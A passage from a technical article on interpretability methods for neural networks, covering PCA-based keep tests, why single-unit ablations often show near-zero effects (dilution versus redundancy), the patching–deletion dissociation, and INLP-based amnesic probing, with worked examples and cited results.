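5. On new inputs, replace the component's output with $m + P_kd$ and run the rest of the network.
6. Compute the sufficiency score $S(P_k)$ for each $k$ and plot it against $k$.

The curve starts at 0, where only the average remains, and ends at 1, where nothing is missing. In between, it can fall, or it can rise above 1, because some directions push the output away from the right answer. If the curve rises steeply at the start, a few directions restore most of the function.

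The inputs in step 5 must be new because PCA can fit chance patterns. The deviations of 50 recorded outputs from their mean span at most 49 dimensions, so 49 directions reproduce those outputs perfectly, whatever the component does. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* avoids the problem by using 10 million vectors for each type of activation. Repeating the analysis on five fresh samples of that size gave nearly identical results. The paper also leaves out vectors of extreme length, since a few outliers can inflate the variance along one direction.

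Step 5 restores the component's average output, so the performance gap should also be measured from that average. Suppose a model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.0 with the component intact, 2.1 when the component's output is replaced by its average, and 2.5 when it is replaced by zeros. If the researcher measures the gap from zeros, the average alone closes 80% of it, without any principal directions.

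### A signal shared by 100 neurons

Suppose a component has 100 neurons. Each carries the same signal $s$ plus its own independent noise, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The rest of the network reads only the average of the 100 neurons.

Each neuron then has variance 2, and any two neurons have covariance 1. In matrix form,

$$C = I + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of 100 ones. The direction $u = (0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ has eigenvalue $1 + 100 = 101$. Along any direction at right angles to $u$, the entries add up to zero, so the shared signal cancels and only noise with variance 1 remains. The covariance matrix therefore has one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine of 1. The total variance is 200, and the top direction holds 50.5% of it.

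Keeping only this direction restores the readout exactly. For an input where $s = 2$ and the noise averages 0.1 across the neurons, the readout is 2.1. The projection of the output onto $u$ is 21, and writing $21u$ back sets every neuron to 2.1, so the average is still 2.1. The 99 discarded directions hold nearly half of the variance, but they contain only the neurons' deviations from their average, which cancel in the readout. So $S(P_1) = 1$, although deleting any one neuron would remove only a hundredth of the signal.

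A random direction in the same space restores 1% of the readout on average, and a random $k$-dimensional subspace restores $k$%. The high score therefore depends on finding the right direction. PCA finds it here because the neurons' signals add up along $u$ while their noise does not. With 1,000 neurons, the top eigenvalue would be 1,001 and the others would still be 1, so a signal spread over more neurons is easier for PCA to find. If the neurons shared five independent signals, PCA would need about five directions.

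The keep test can succeed even if the readout isn't an average. If the rest of the network read only the first neuron in the example above, that neuron would still receive 2.1, close to the signal of 2, and would lose only its own noise. A successful keep test therefore shows that the principal subspace carries the signal, but not which neurons the later layers read.

### What PCA guarantees

PCA discards the least variance possible for a given number of directions. To see how this relates to function, let $L(h)$ be the network's loss when the component writes $h$, and let $\delta = (I - P_k)d$ be the part that the keep test discards. For small $\delta$,

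$$L(h - \delta) \approx L(h) - g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, which gives its slope in each direction, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives its curvature.

The average of $|\delta|^2$ equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, $\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$, and no other subspace of $k$ dimensions makes it smaller. But the loss depends on $g$ and $H$ as well. PCA is sure to minimise the loss only under further conditions, for example if the gradient term averages to zero and the curvature has the same value $c$ in every direction. The average increase in loss is then about

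$$\frac{c}{2}\,(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots).$$

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves a similar result for a score that measures how well a set of directions preserves a classifier's predictions. PCA maximises this score if the later layers preserve all distances between activations and the classifier is right on every example. The paper calls these assumptions "extremely stringent" and notes that the most accurate reconstruction of a layer does not necessarily give the most accurate predictions.

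PCA can fail badly even on a component with only two outputs. For example, the first output might have variance 100 but no effect on later layers, while the second has variance 1 and determines the answer. The top principal direction would then keep 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, but its sufficiency score would be 0 because it keeps none of the function.

The share of variance can mislead in the opposite direction too. In the 100-neuron component, a researcher who chose $k$ to reach a standard share of variance would keep far too many directions:

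| Target share of variance | Directions needed | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 60 | 1 |
| 95% | 90 | 1 |
| 99% | 98 | 1 |

In real models too, a direction's variance is only loosely related to its function. Salfati (2026), in *Quantization Dominates Rank Reduction for KV-Cache Compression*, ranked directions in GPT-2 by their variance and by the damage caused by removing them, and found a correlation of 0.38 between the two rankings.

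The expansion also becomes inaccurate when the discarded part is large. Attention heads put most of their weight on the tokens with the highest scores, and a large enough change can alter which token scores highest. No smooth approximation around the intact output describes such jumps well. When Salfati cut each head of the model Mistral 7B from 128 dimensions to 32, the token with the most attention changed in 10.4% of cases.

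### Choosing directions by their effect

If the rest of the network were a single linear readout $w \cdot h$, the best direction to keep would be that of $w$, which would restore the readout perfectly for any data. Real components feed many nonlinear computations, so researchers instead look for directions that both vary and have an effect. When the directions vary independently and affect separate outputs, researchers can score each one by multiplying its variance by the square of its effect per unit. In the two-output component, the first direction scores $100 \times 0^2 = 0$ and the second scores $1 \times 1^2 = 1$, so this method correctly ranks the second higher.

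Salfati applies this idea to value vectors, the vectors that an attention head weights and adds up to form its output. Ordinary PCA on the value vectors finds the directions along which tokens differ most, but attention may average those differences away. Salfati runs PCA on the weighted sums instead. If $V$ is the matrix of value vectors, with one row per token, and $\alpha$ is the matrix of attention weights, the new directions are the top eigenvectors of

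$$V^\top \alpha^\top \alpha V.$$

For fixed attention weights, these directions minimise the squared error in the head's output. Salfati also states a general theorem for any linear layer followed by a differentiable function, but the proof merges two projections that have other matrices between them, and the general formula can pick the wrong directions. The result for value vectors doesn't require merging them, because the attention weights combine tokens while the projection acts on the dimensions of each vector.

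In GPT-2, the new directions did considerably better than ordinary PCA. Perplexity, a transformation of the loss for which lower is better, was 43.99 in the intact model. Keeping 32 of the 64 dimensions in each head raised it to 130.95 with PCA but only to 85.36 with the new directions. Salfati reports that the new directions recover 52% of the damage and PCA recovers 0%. PCA's figure is zero by definition because recovery is measured relative to the damage under PCA, so it doesn't mean that the principal subspace carries no function. Another analysis in the paper gives a PCA perplexity of 104.14 at the same rank, which would reduce the 52% to 31%.

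Adding more information about the later layers lowered perplexity only to about 82, nearly twice that of the intact model, so a better choice of directions was not enough to make half of the dimensions sufficient. Storing all 64 dimensions at low precision gave a perplexity of 44.57, compared with 96.71 for 16 dimensions at full precision in the same amount of memory. GPT-2 apparently needs a little information from most dimensions, rather than exact values in a few, to predict general text.

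Another method adds the model's response to the criterion of PCA. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, train small image classifiers to imitate a large one on only a few classes. They want to copy only the part of each layer that matters for those classes. For each input, they take the activation $a$, with its average subtracted, and a response vector $c$. In the simplest version, $c$ is the gradient of the margin, the log-probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. They then choose the subspace $U$ that maximises

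$$E[\langle a, c\rangle_U] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,E[\langle a, a\rangle_U] + \beta\, E[\langle c, c\rangle_U],$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_U$ is the dot product within the subspace. The first term estimates how much the subspace contributes to the margin. The second is the variance that PCA maximises, and the third rewards directions to which the margin is sensitive. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary PCA. Chormai and colleagues set $\beta$ to the square root of the total variance of $a$ divided by that of $c$, so that neither dominates merely because of its scale.

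In the two-output component, suppose the second output is always 1 or −1 and its sign decides between two classes. The margin is the absolute value of this output, so $c$ is $(0,\ 1)$ or $(0,\ -1)$, with the same sign as the output. The first direction scores $100/\beta$ and the second $1 + 1/\beta + \beta$. With the recommended $\beta = \sqrt{101}$, the scores are 9.95 and 11.15, so the method correctly but narrowly picks the second direction. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are 100 and 3, so it wrongly picks the first, as PCA does.

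A third approach learns which directions to keep. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions, the matrix counterpart of principal directions in data. They trained a mask value between 0 and 1 for each direction, with a penalty for keeping many. The learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than the same method did with the largest directions or random ones.

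In the attention head that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely, a direction's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. The largest direction mainly marks the first token of the text. The direction that separates names from actions, which should be more useful for choosing the right name, ranks seventh in size, and one that responds strongly to names ranks 28th. A researcher who kept only the top six directions would lose both.

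A keep test is easier to pass when directions are chosen for their effect on the model's response. Such directions tend to score well on the inputs used to choose them, and some may work through routes that the network doesn't normally use. PCA chooses directions using only the component's outputs, so a high score for a principal subspace is less likely to result from the search itself.

### How many directions real components need

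*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* ran keep tests on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. The metric was the loss on general text, and the gap ran from zero ablation to the intact model. The table shows how many dimensions were needed to close 99% of the gap:

| Activation | Share of dimensions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
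| Attention output | 39.1% | 1,600 |
| MLP output | 95.3% | 3,900 |
| Residual stream | 96.9% | 3,970 |

None of these subspaces is small, and the MLP output is barely compressible by this standard. The gap differs across the three rows because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, while zeroing one attention layer removes a single update. One percent of the gap is therefore a much larger loss for the residual stream, which needed the most dimensions even though its target was easier in absolute terms.

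The paper also measured effective rank, which summarises how evenly variation is spread over the directions. Each singular value is divided by the sum of all of them, and the effective rank is $e$ raised to the entropy of the resulting shares. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every model tested, but not always a lower one than the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the residual stream.

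A component with a high effective rank can still have a compact function, because effective rank describes the component's activity and not how later layers use it. Up to a common scale factor, the 100-neuron component has one singular value of $\sqrt{101}$ and 99 singular values of 1. Its effective rank is therefore 88, yet one direction restores the entire readout.

Some of the compactness of single attention heads comes from the architecture. Each head in GPT-2 small writes through a narrow matrix, so its output varies in at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Keeping those 64 restores the head completely, whatever its function. Eight dimensions are about 1% of the residual stream but an eighth of the dimensions the head can write to, and the eighth is the fairer measure of how compact the head's function is.

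In some networks, it takes far fewer principal directions than neurons to capture most of a layer's variance. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the two in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In its first fully connected layer, 42 principal directions account for 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share takes the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. These counts measure only variance, but in most layers, removing the top principal directions also hurt accuracy more than removing the top neurons, which suggests that the principal directions matter for the network's function too.

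A stricter threshold can make the same kind of network look much less compact. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unneeded neurons, reports that AlexNet's next layer needs 2,234 of its 4,096 principal directions to reach 95% of the variance. Some of the difference may come from comparing different layers, but the long tail of small directions probably accounts for much of it. In the 100-neuron component, raising the target from 50% to 95% of the variance increases the number of directions from 1 to 90 without restoring any more function.

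### One task or all text

Restoring a component's performance can take thousands of directions on general text but only a few on one task. Suppose a component handles 50 unrelated tasks with four directions each. Restoring its performance on all text takes 200 directions, but prompts from one task require only four.

The recorded inputs also determine which directions PCA finds. Suppose a task arises on one input in 1,000, and the variance along its direction is 25 on those inputs. Over general text, the variance along this direction then averages 0.025. If unrelated directions have a steady variance of 0.1, PCA on general text ranks the task's direction below all of them. On prompts from the task alone, the same direction would rank near the top.

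Ahmad and colleagues tested single tasks on GPT-2 small. Besides indirect object identification, they used a task in which the model must produce a number greater than an earlier one and a task in which it must choose the right gendered pronoun. They masked directions throughout the whole model, and the table shows how closely the masked model matched the original:

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model |
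|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 9% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater number | 5% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3% | 0.13 | 86% |

A few directions are enough for the pronoun task, where accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. In indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The paper describes the loss on the other two tasks as minimal, but for the greater-number task that description is hard to reconcile with a match in only a third of cases.

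The baseline value also keeps these counts low. In most of the matrices, Ahmad and colleagues filled the discarded directions with values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages or zeros. Those values supply everything the two prompts share, so the kept directions only have to carry the difference. They also chose the directions by training on the task, so the percentages don't show how many principal directions would be enough.

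Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had earlier found an even smaller subspace in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and identified "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token in the text. The researchers collected these vectors on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages and kept the top three principal directions. These directions held only 65–80% of the variance, but the heads worked as well with them as with the full vectors.

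The number three probably depends on the task as much as on the heads. Each question offered the four letters A, B, C and D, and four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. In the head that Lieberum and colleagues plotted, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. A test with ten possible answers could require up to nine dimensions in the same heads.

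Lieberum and colleagues then changed the prompts to see what the three directions represent. New separators or a missing introduction made little difference, so the directions don't depend on the exact format. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the same three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They were sufficient for choosing among the original letters, but other labels also depend on directions that weren't needed for the original prompts.

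## Why deleting one part at a time reads near zero

Deleting one neuron or direction of a distributed component often changes almost nothing, even when the network depends on the component as a whole. The deleted part may be irrelevant, but deleting a part that matters can also have little measurable effect. The component's effect may be spread across so many parts that each contribution is too small to notice (dilution), or the remaining parts may be able to produce the full effect without the deleted one (redundancy).

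### Dilution

In the 100-neuron component from the previous section, neuron $i$ carries a shared signal $s$ plus its own noise $e_i$, all with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rest of the network reads the average of the neurons. Suppose a researcher deletes $m$ neurons by setting them to zero. The readout then changes by

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(s + e_i) = \frac{m s + e_1 + \dots + e_m}{100}.$$

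The signal is the same in every neuron, so $ms$ has variance $m^2$. The noises are independent, so their sum has variance of only $m$. The average squared error is therefore

$$\frac{m^2 + m}{10{,}000}.$$

| Neurons deleted | Squared error | Share of the full gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.255 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 100% |

The effects of the 100 single deletions add up to only 2% of the gap, although no neuron has a backup. Each deletion removes a hundredth of the readout, but squaring the error makes that loss look far smaller, as it did for the component with ten equal parts.

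Keeping a single neuron also does little, leaving a squared error of 0.99 and closing about 2% of the gap. But the shared direction $u$ passes both tests. Keeping it restores the readout exactly, and deleting it subtracts the neurons' average from each of them, which leaves the readout at zero. The tests seem to give conflicting results about this component only if a researcher keeps $u$ for one test and deletes single neurons for the other.

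*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar reading in a language model. Disabling one unit that separates function words from content words changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. The paper concludes that training spreads each feature over many units, and it recommends deleting the feature's direction, which removes the feature from all of them at once. It describes this spread as redundancy, partly because a larger ablation did more damage than its parts did separately. Dilution can produce the same pattern if the damage grows with the square of the change. In the 100-neuron component, for example, deleting ten neurons does 55 times as much damage as deleting one.

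### Redundancy

Suppose three carriers each add 2 to a decision score that would otherwise be −1, and the network answers correctly whenever the score is positive. With all three, the score is 5. Any one carrier alone brings it to 1, which is enough for a correct answer. Deleting any one leaves 3, so the answer stays the same, and only deleting all three changes it. If the researcher measures only whether the answer is correct, each carrier is sufficient and none is necessary.

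The same three carriers behave differently if the rest of the network starts from another score:

| Score without carriers | With one | With two | With three | Does keeping one restore the answer? | Does deleting one break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | No | No |
| −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | No | Yes |

In the middle row, where the carriers decide by majority vote, both tests on a single carrier read zero.

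In larger groups, both single-carrier tests read zero in most of the possible cases. With 100 equal carriers, the network could require any number of them from 1 to 100 to reach its starting score. Keeping only one carrier preserves the score only if the network requires just one, and deleting one lowers the score only if the network requires all 100. For the 98 numbers in between, both tests read zero.

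In all of these cases the score is additive. Deleting one of three carriers always lowers it by 2, a third of the gap, and the redundancy is only in the answer. A network can also be redundant in the score. Suppose the starting score is −1 and a later neuron passes on at most 2, however much the carriers send it. Three carriers send 6, two send 4 and one sends 2, but the final score is 1 every time. Deleting one carrier now changes neither the answer nor the logit difference, so no measurement of the output after that deletion would reveal the carrier's contribution.

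### Telling dilution from redundancy

The scores of single parts help to separate the two causes, provided that the metric adds up the parts' contributions, as the logit difference roughly does. For $n$ equal parts, the totals are:

| How the parts combine | Sum of the $n$ sufficiency scores | Sum of the $n$ necessity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 1 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | $n$ | 0 |
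| More than one but fewer than $n$ are enough | 0 | 0 |
| All are required | 0 | $n$ |

Pure dilution belongs in the top row. Its single scores are tiny, but they add up to the whole effect.

Published studies rarely report these sums, so their results often fit both explanations. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They used activation patching to find attention heads that help the model answer "red" from memory. They then set these heads to zero, all together or one at a time, and counted how often the answer changed to the colour in the picture.

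| Model | Heads | Flips from deleting all | Flips from deleting the most important head | Share of group flips that no single head produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 35.3% |

Lietzow and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to redundancy. But they also report that deleting single heads lowered the logit margin of the remembered answer by 0.2 to 1.7, even where the effect was spread over many heads. Deleting a head that had a perfect substitute would not have lowered the margin. Much of the effect in Qwen-VL 7B could therefore be dilution, with each head contributing too little to push the answer over the threshold.

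Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give a better case for redundancy. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons in six different layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 100 prompts, the researchers removed all other MLP neurons in those layers except four that matter for many kinds of text. They then tried every subset of the six and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

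| Neurons removed from the six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Keeping only the strongest of the six neurons recovers 86% of the gap between removing all six and removing none, but deleting only that neuron loses less than 1% of the gap. Both tests use the same neuron, metric, baseline value and gap, so the mismatches described earlier can't explain the difference. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting" because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other.

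But the neurons' votes might still simply add up in the logits. Suppose that words beginning with a vowel hold 99.9% of the probability after "an", and that each of six neurons adds 1.9 to their logits. Lowering those logits by $t$ gives a KL divergence of

$$0.999\,t + \ln(0.999\,e^{-t} + 0.001).$$

Deleting one neuron gives $t = 1.9$ and a KL divergence of 0.004, while deleting all six gives $t = 11.4$ and a divergence of 4.5. Each neuron supplies a sixth of the logit difference, but deleting it alone produces less than a thousandth of the divergence from deleting all six, because the right words start with a much larger logit lead than they need. The results of Shilov and colleagues therefore establish redundancy in the prediction, but not in the logits.

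### Early studies of single units

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set units in image classifiers to zero in random order and recorded how accuracy fell as they deleted more. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the same images, the five that performed best on new images lost less accuracy when units were deleted than the five that performed worst. A near-zero effect from deleting a single unit can therefore be a sign of a well-trained network.

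Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units matter more. For each unit they compared $\mu_{\max}$, its average activity for its favourite class, with $\mu_{-\max}$, its average activity for all other classes:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a larger network for colour photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues suggest that selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful. However, they deleted units one at a time, so a selective unit with a duplicate would also look unimportant.

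Work by Morcos and colleagues also suggests one way training can create duplicates. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. They reasoned that a network could copy memorised information into several directions to keep it from being lost, but would make only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate. As they predicted, networks trained on random labels with dropout lost little accuracy until the deleted fraction reached the dropout rate, then declined much faster than networks trained on true labels. If a feature has three copies, deleting 30% of units at random has about a 3% chance of destroying all three, and deleting 80% has a 51% chance.

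Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, deleted units from a much smaller digit classifier, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Deleting a single unit from the first layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 percentage points. Four of the 20 units had little effect, and their incoming weights had barely changed during training, so they were probably irrelevant rather than redundant. Dilution is also limited in a layer of 20 units, because the average share is 5%.

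Meyes and colleagues then deleted pairs of units and looked for more damage than the two single deletions caused in total. For one pair, the network misread more than half of all sixes only when both units were gone. They interpret this as redundancy, which is accurate as a description of the network's answers. But an answer depends on whether the evidence for it passes a threshold, so two units that add separate evidence for a six could give the same result if the network had enough evidence to lose either one but not both.

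*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) cites both studies for the claim that redundancy makes single-unit ablation uninformative. That claim is too strong for the study by Meyes and colleagues, who found one unit whose deletion reduced the network's accuracy by nearly half. Later work on attention heads found a similarly uneven pattern, and the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that a few heads are critical while most are dispensable. If researchers establish this by deleting heads one at a time, it does not show that a model could lose all the dispensable heads at once.

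### Khemais's dissociation theorem

Patching and deletion can disagree about a single carrier even if the carriers' contributions simply add up. Khemais proves this for an idealised network that writes

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\,v_i$$

to the residual stream on input $x$. Each carrier has a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input, and $F_0$ is everything else. A linear readout $\psi$ with a constant $b$ turns the result into a decision score,

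$$s(x) = \psi(F(x)) + b,$$

whose sign determines the answer. A carrier therefore affects the score through a single number, its weight $\beta_i = \psi(v_i)$.

The theorem compares two interventions on an input $x_B$. Patching replaces the carrier's strength with its strength on another input, $x_A$. Deletion replaces it with zero. The score changes by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)], \qquad \text{deletion: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

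The proof only replaces one term of the sum, but it relies on three assumptions. The carriers must add up along fixed directions, the readout must be linear, and deleting a carrier must leave $F_0$ and the other carriers unchanged. Khemais also assumes that the carriers span few dimensions, but the proof does not use this.

The score change from patching a carrier does not limit the size of the change from deleting it, or vice versa. A carrier with weight 1 and strength 3 on both inputs shifts the score by 0 when patched and by −3 when deleted. Patching can't detect this carrier because its strength is the same on both inputs. A carrier with the same weight that is nearly 0 on $x_B$ but strong on $x_A$ shifts the score a lot when patched and very little when deleted. The two changes differ by $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_A)$, so for a carrier with a nonzero weight they are equal exactly when its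 strength on $x_A$ is 0.

Khemais uses the theorem to construct the example described earlier, in which patching any one carrier flips the answer on $x_B$ but deleting it does not. The construction works for two or more carriers. With four carriers, the rest of the network contributes 1 to the score and each carrier contributes −0.5, so the score is −1. Deleting one carrier raises the score to −0.5, deleting two raises it to 0, and flipping the answer takes three deletions. Deletion only removes support for the current answer, while patching also adds evidence for the other one. No later component in this model reacts to the damage, so self-repair does not contribute to the difference.

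Lietzow and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. When they copied a single head's output from a run where the question was about the colour in the picture into a run where it was about the usual colour, the answer flipped in 26.9–74.0% of cases. In Qwen-VL 7B, setting any single head to zero flipped at most 9.4% of answers.

Khemais tested the theory on small four-layer transformers that look up a key in a list of three key–value pairs. A marker indicates the format of the next token, which is either the key itself or a disguised key that the network must first decode by undoing a fixed substitution. In one trained network, a search found a single site where patching was sufficient, the output of the first MLP layer. Copying this output from a run in the other format moved the score by a median of 104% of the difference between the runs and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. With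 the weights at the same site ablated, the network still answered correctly in 57% of cases.

Patching and deletion gave different results at the same site in this network, but deletion still broke 43% of the answers, which is far from the extreme case in the theorem. The two interventions may also have covered different parts of the output. Patching replaced all of it, while the ablation procedure Khemais describes removes at most eight directions from an MLP layer.

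The assumptions are also easier to meet in these networks than in ordinary language models. Khemais left out the final normalisation, which makes the readout exactly linear. Additivity still fails whenever a deleted attention head feeds the MLP layer after it. If $r$ is the residual stream after the head has written $\eta$ to it, and $g$ stands for normalisation followed by the MLP layer, then deleting the head changes the MLP layer's output by

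$$g(r - \eta) - g(r).$$

The theorem treats this change as zero. Khemais measured how much such interactions moved the score in 39 combinations of deleted carriers across five networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the idealised model predicted the damaged network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations failed on the full set, so interaction size ranks cases but gives no clear threshold for trusting the theorem. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, measured interactions in the same networks and found a median total interaction of 0.30 logits. The medians were 0.31 within layers and 0.59 between layers, and the two kinds often partly cancelled out.

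### When a single deletion is informative

Deleting one part works well as a test if the function is concentrated in that part and nothing else duplicates it. Shilov and colleagues found such a neuron in a group that copies names from earlier in the text. Removing it alone raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, a larger increase than removing all six neurons in the group for "an" caused. The most important head in PaliGemma 3B is a less extreme example.

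Deleting one part at a time also works when the network needs several parts together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this can happen in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one. Deleting or corrupting each part in turn then finds all of them in a single pass. For parallel heads that can replace each other, they recommend restoring the parts one at a time instead.

A large effect from deleting one part shows only that the network needs that part while the other parts are in place. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers two components where removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. This happens, for example, if one adds 3 to a score and the other subtracts 3. The paper counts both as important because it requires the important components to be sufficient regardless of which other components remain.

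One of Khemais's small transformers comes close to this case. Deleting one direction from a single attention head made the network give a particular wrong answer on 93% of inputs in the plain format, where the displayed token is the key itself. By this test, the head is necessary for the plain format. But when Khemais also deleted directions from the MLP layer after the head, the network answered 99.7% of plain-format inputs correctly and failed on the disguised keys instead.

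## Deleting enough at once to test necessity

If deleting one part of a distributed component has no visible effect, a researcher can delete more parts at once. How many she needs to delete depends on how the parts combine. If a function needs any $r$ of $n$ equal parts, it fails only when fewer than $r$ survive, so she must delete at least $n - r + 1$. For example, if any 30 of 100 parts are enough, she must delete at least 71. But deleting that much of a network at random can also break it, so she needs a good way to choose what to delete.

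### Why deleting a probe's direction is not enough

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction. A common necessity test deletes this direction from the activations and checks whether the network can still do its task.

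*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with this test using a small example. Suppose a property $y$ is either 1 or −1, and the network writes it twice, as $h = (y,\ y)$. The probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,\ y)$, and a newly trained probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without error. The network fails if later layers use the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still there, and is unaffected if they use the second. Either way, the experiment doesn't test whether the network can do without $y$.

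The example depends on which direction the probe picks. If the probe had weighted both coordinates equally, deleting its direction would have left $(0,\ 0)$. But training rewards a probe for telling the classes apart, and the best direction for that can differ from the one along which the network writes the property. Let $h = (y,\ 2y + e)$, where $e$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The first coordinate gives $y$ without error, so a probe can ignore the second. After the researcher deletes the first coordinate, the sign of the second still matches $y$ in about 98% of cases. Now suppose she instead deletes the direction $(1,\ 2)/\sqrt5$, which joins the average activations of the two classes. Along the remaining direction, $(2,\ -1)/\sqrt5$, the activation is

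$$\frac{2y - (2y + e)}{\sqrt5} = -\frac{e}{\sqrt5},$$

which contains no trace of $y$.

The subspace that is best for reading a property is not always the best one to delete, because its complement can contain the same information. Unlike probe accuracies, the variances of a subspace and its complement add up to a fixed total, so deleting the subspace that holds the most variance leaves the least variance behind.

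### Iterative nullspace projection

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It deletes directions until no linear probe works:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation. If there are several classes, the probe has one direction for each, and all of them go.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and project out its directions too.
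4. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance.
5. Delete the whole collected subspace while the network runs, and measure its performance on the task.

If the rows of a matrix $W$ are a probe's directions, the nullspace of $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. If $P$ is the projection onto this nullspace, then $WPh = 0$ for every activation $h$, so the original probe gives the same output for every projected activation.

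INLP needs labelled data and a new probe for every round, and it often deletes more than necessary. In the example with $h = (y,\ 2y + e)$, it could delete the first coordinate in one round and the second in the next. This would delete the noise along with $y$, although deleting the direction $(1,\ 2)/\sqrt5$ alone would have removed $y$. If a network fails after such a deletion, the cause may be the loss of something other than the property.

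### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned INLP into a necessity test in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and deleted grammatical properties from its final activations, just before the word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can hurt performance. In the setting below, BERT can see the word it has to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion is about 94%.

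| Deleted property | Accuracy of a probe before deletion | Accuracy of always naming the commonest class | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
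| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

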